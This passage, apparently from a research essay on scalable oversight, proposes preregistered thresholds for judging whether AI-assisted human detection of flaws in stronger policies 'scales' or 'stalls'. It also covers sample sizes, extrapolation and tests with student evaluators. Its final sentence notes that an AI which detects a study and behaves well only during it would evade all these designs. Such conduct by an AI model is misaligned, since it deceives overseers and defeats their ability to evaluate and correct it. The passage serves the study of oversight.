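With nine pairings and several measures, people will be able to find numbers that support either a hopeful or a worrying conclusion. Researchers should therefore write down beforehand what would count as scaling or stalling. They can then publish a hash of the document, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. Wang did this before each stage of the judge experiments.

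The thresholds below are a proposal. They compare the first generation with the last, using each policy's own generation of critic.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Scaling | Detection with help has not fallen by more than 5 points, according to its 95% interval |
| Stalling | The assistance benefit has fallen and the log-odds difference between helped and unaided detection has shrunk, and both 95% intervals exclude zero |
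| No verdict | Anything else |

The result should be "no verdict", rather than scaling or stalling, if unaided detection has fallen by less than 15 points, because the capability gap has then hardly widened. The same applies if the false-alarm rate with help has risen by more than 5 points, or if later checks overturn more than 5% of the answer key.

The log-odds condition separates stalling from a steady delay. If detection falls along the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, a steady delay keeps the log-odds difference constant even after the benefit in percentage points starts to shrink. For the imaginary policy described earlier, the difference rises from 1.10 to 1.25 to 1.35, so assistance isn't stalling on this test, although the benefit fell from 30 points to 20. This result would be inconclusive until another generation showed whether the delay lasted.

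Establishing scaling takes more data than establishing stalling. With 784 judgments per cell, an observed fall of 7 points in the benefit excludes zero. But to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point fall in helped detection when none has occurred, researchers need 0.5 × (2.8 / 0.05)² = 1,568 judgments in each of the two helped cells. A smaller study could find stalling but could rarely confirm scaling, so a null result from it shouldn't reassure anyone. Researchers with a null result should report how large an effect it rules out, as Elasky and colleagues did.

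Experiments need to judge serious flaws separately, with a stricter limit on the share missed. Even if assisted evaluators catch all 300 serious flaws in a test, the true miss rate could be as high as about 1%.

Researchers should run a pilot before setting the thresholds. Wang had chosen as a threshold the point at which a judge was fooled on half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected. With the strongest judge, the share levelled off just below half, so small fluctuations decided whether and when a run reached the threshold. Wang ended up giving more weight to a lower threshold, which was sensible but is the kind of choice that fixed thresholds are supposed to prevent.

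### Beyond the largest gap tested

Even a clear finding that oversight scales applies only to the gaps the study covered. Suppose detection rates for three equally spaced generations, with 784 judgments each, are near 50% and lie roughly on a straight line. The line's 95% margin is about 3 points either way at the third generation. Two generations later it is about 8 points, which may still look precise. But that margin assumes the line stays straight. Detection could collapse once critiques depend on ideas the evaluators have never learned, and earlier data might show no sign of it.

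Researchers can test the extrapolation one step at a time. Before a new policy comes out, they predict the missed-flaw rate with help from the earlier generations and publish the prediction. After the release, they measure the actual rate. Several correct predictions in a row would justify some confidence about the next generation, though much less about the fifth one after it. One badly wrong prediction would show that the trend can break.

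Researchers could study wider capability gaps now by testing less skilled evaluators. A student with one year of programming is further behind today's policies than a professional is, perhaps about as far as the professional will be behind the policies of a few years from now. Researchers could plot the rate at which each group misses flaws with AI help against the capability gap. If both groups have the same miss rate wherever their gaps overlap, the students' results at wider gaps are a reasonable forecast for professionals. If professionals do better at the same gap, as Wang's results with model judges would suggest, the forecast is too pessimistic, because professionals have knowledge that the gap doesn't measure.

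Experiments with students cannot reproduce flaws that no human could understand. Formal proofs and chess positions allow tests beyond expert ability, but claimed flaws are also easiest to confirm in these tasks. The only way to find out whether a long research plan is sound may be to carry it out. An AI model that detects the study and behaves well only while it lasts would go undetected in all these designs, however many people took part.
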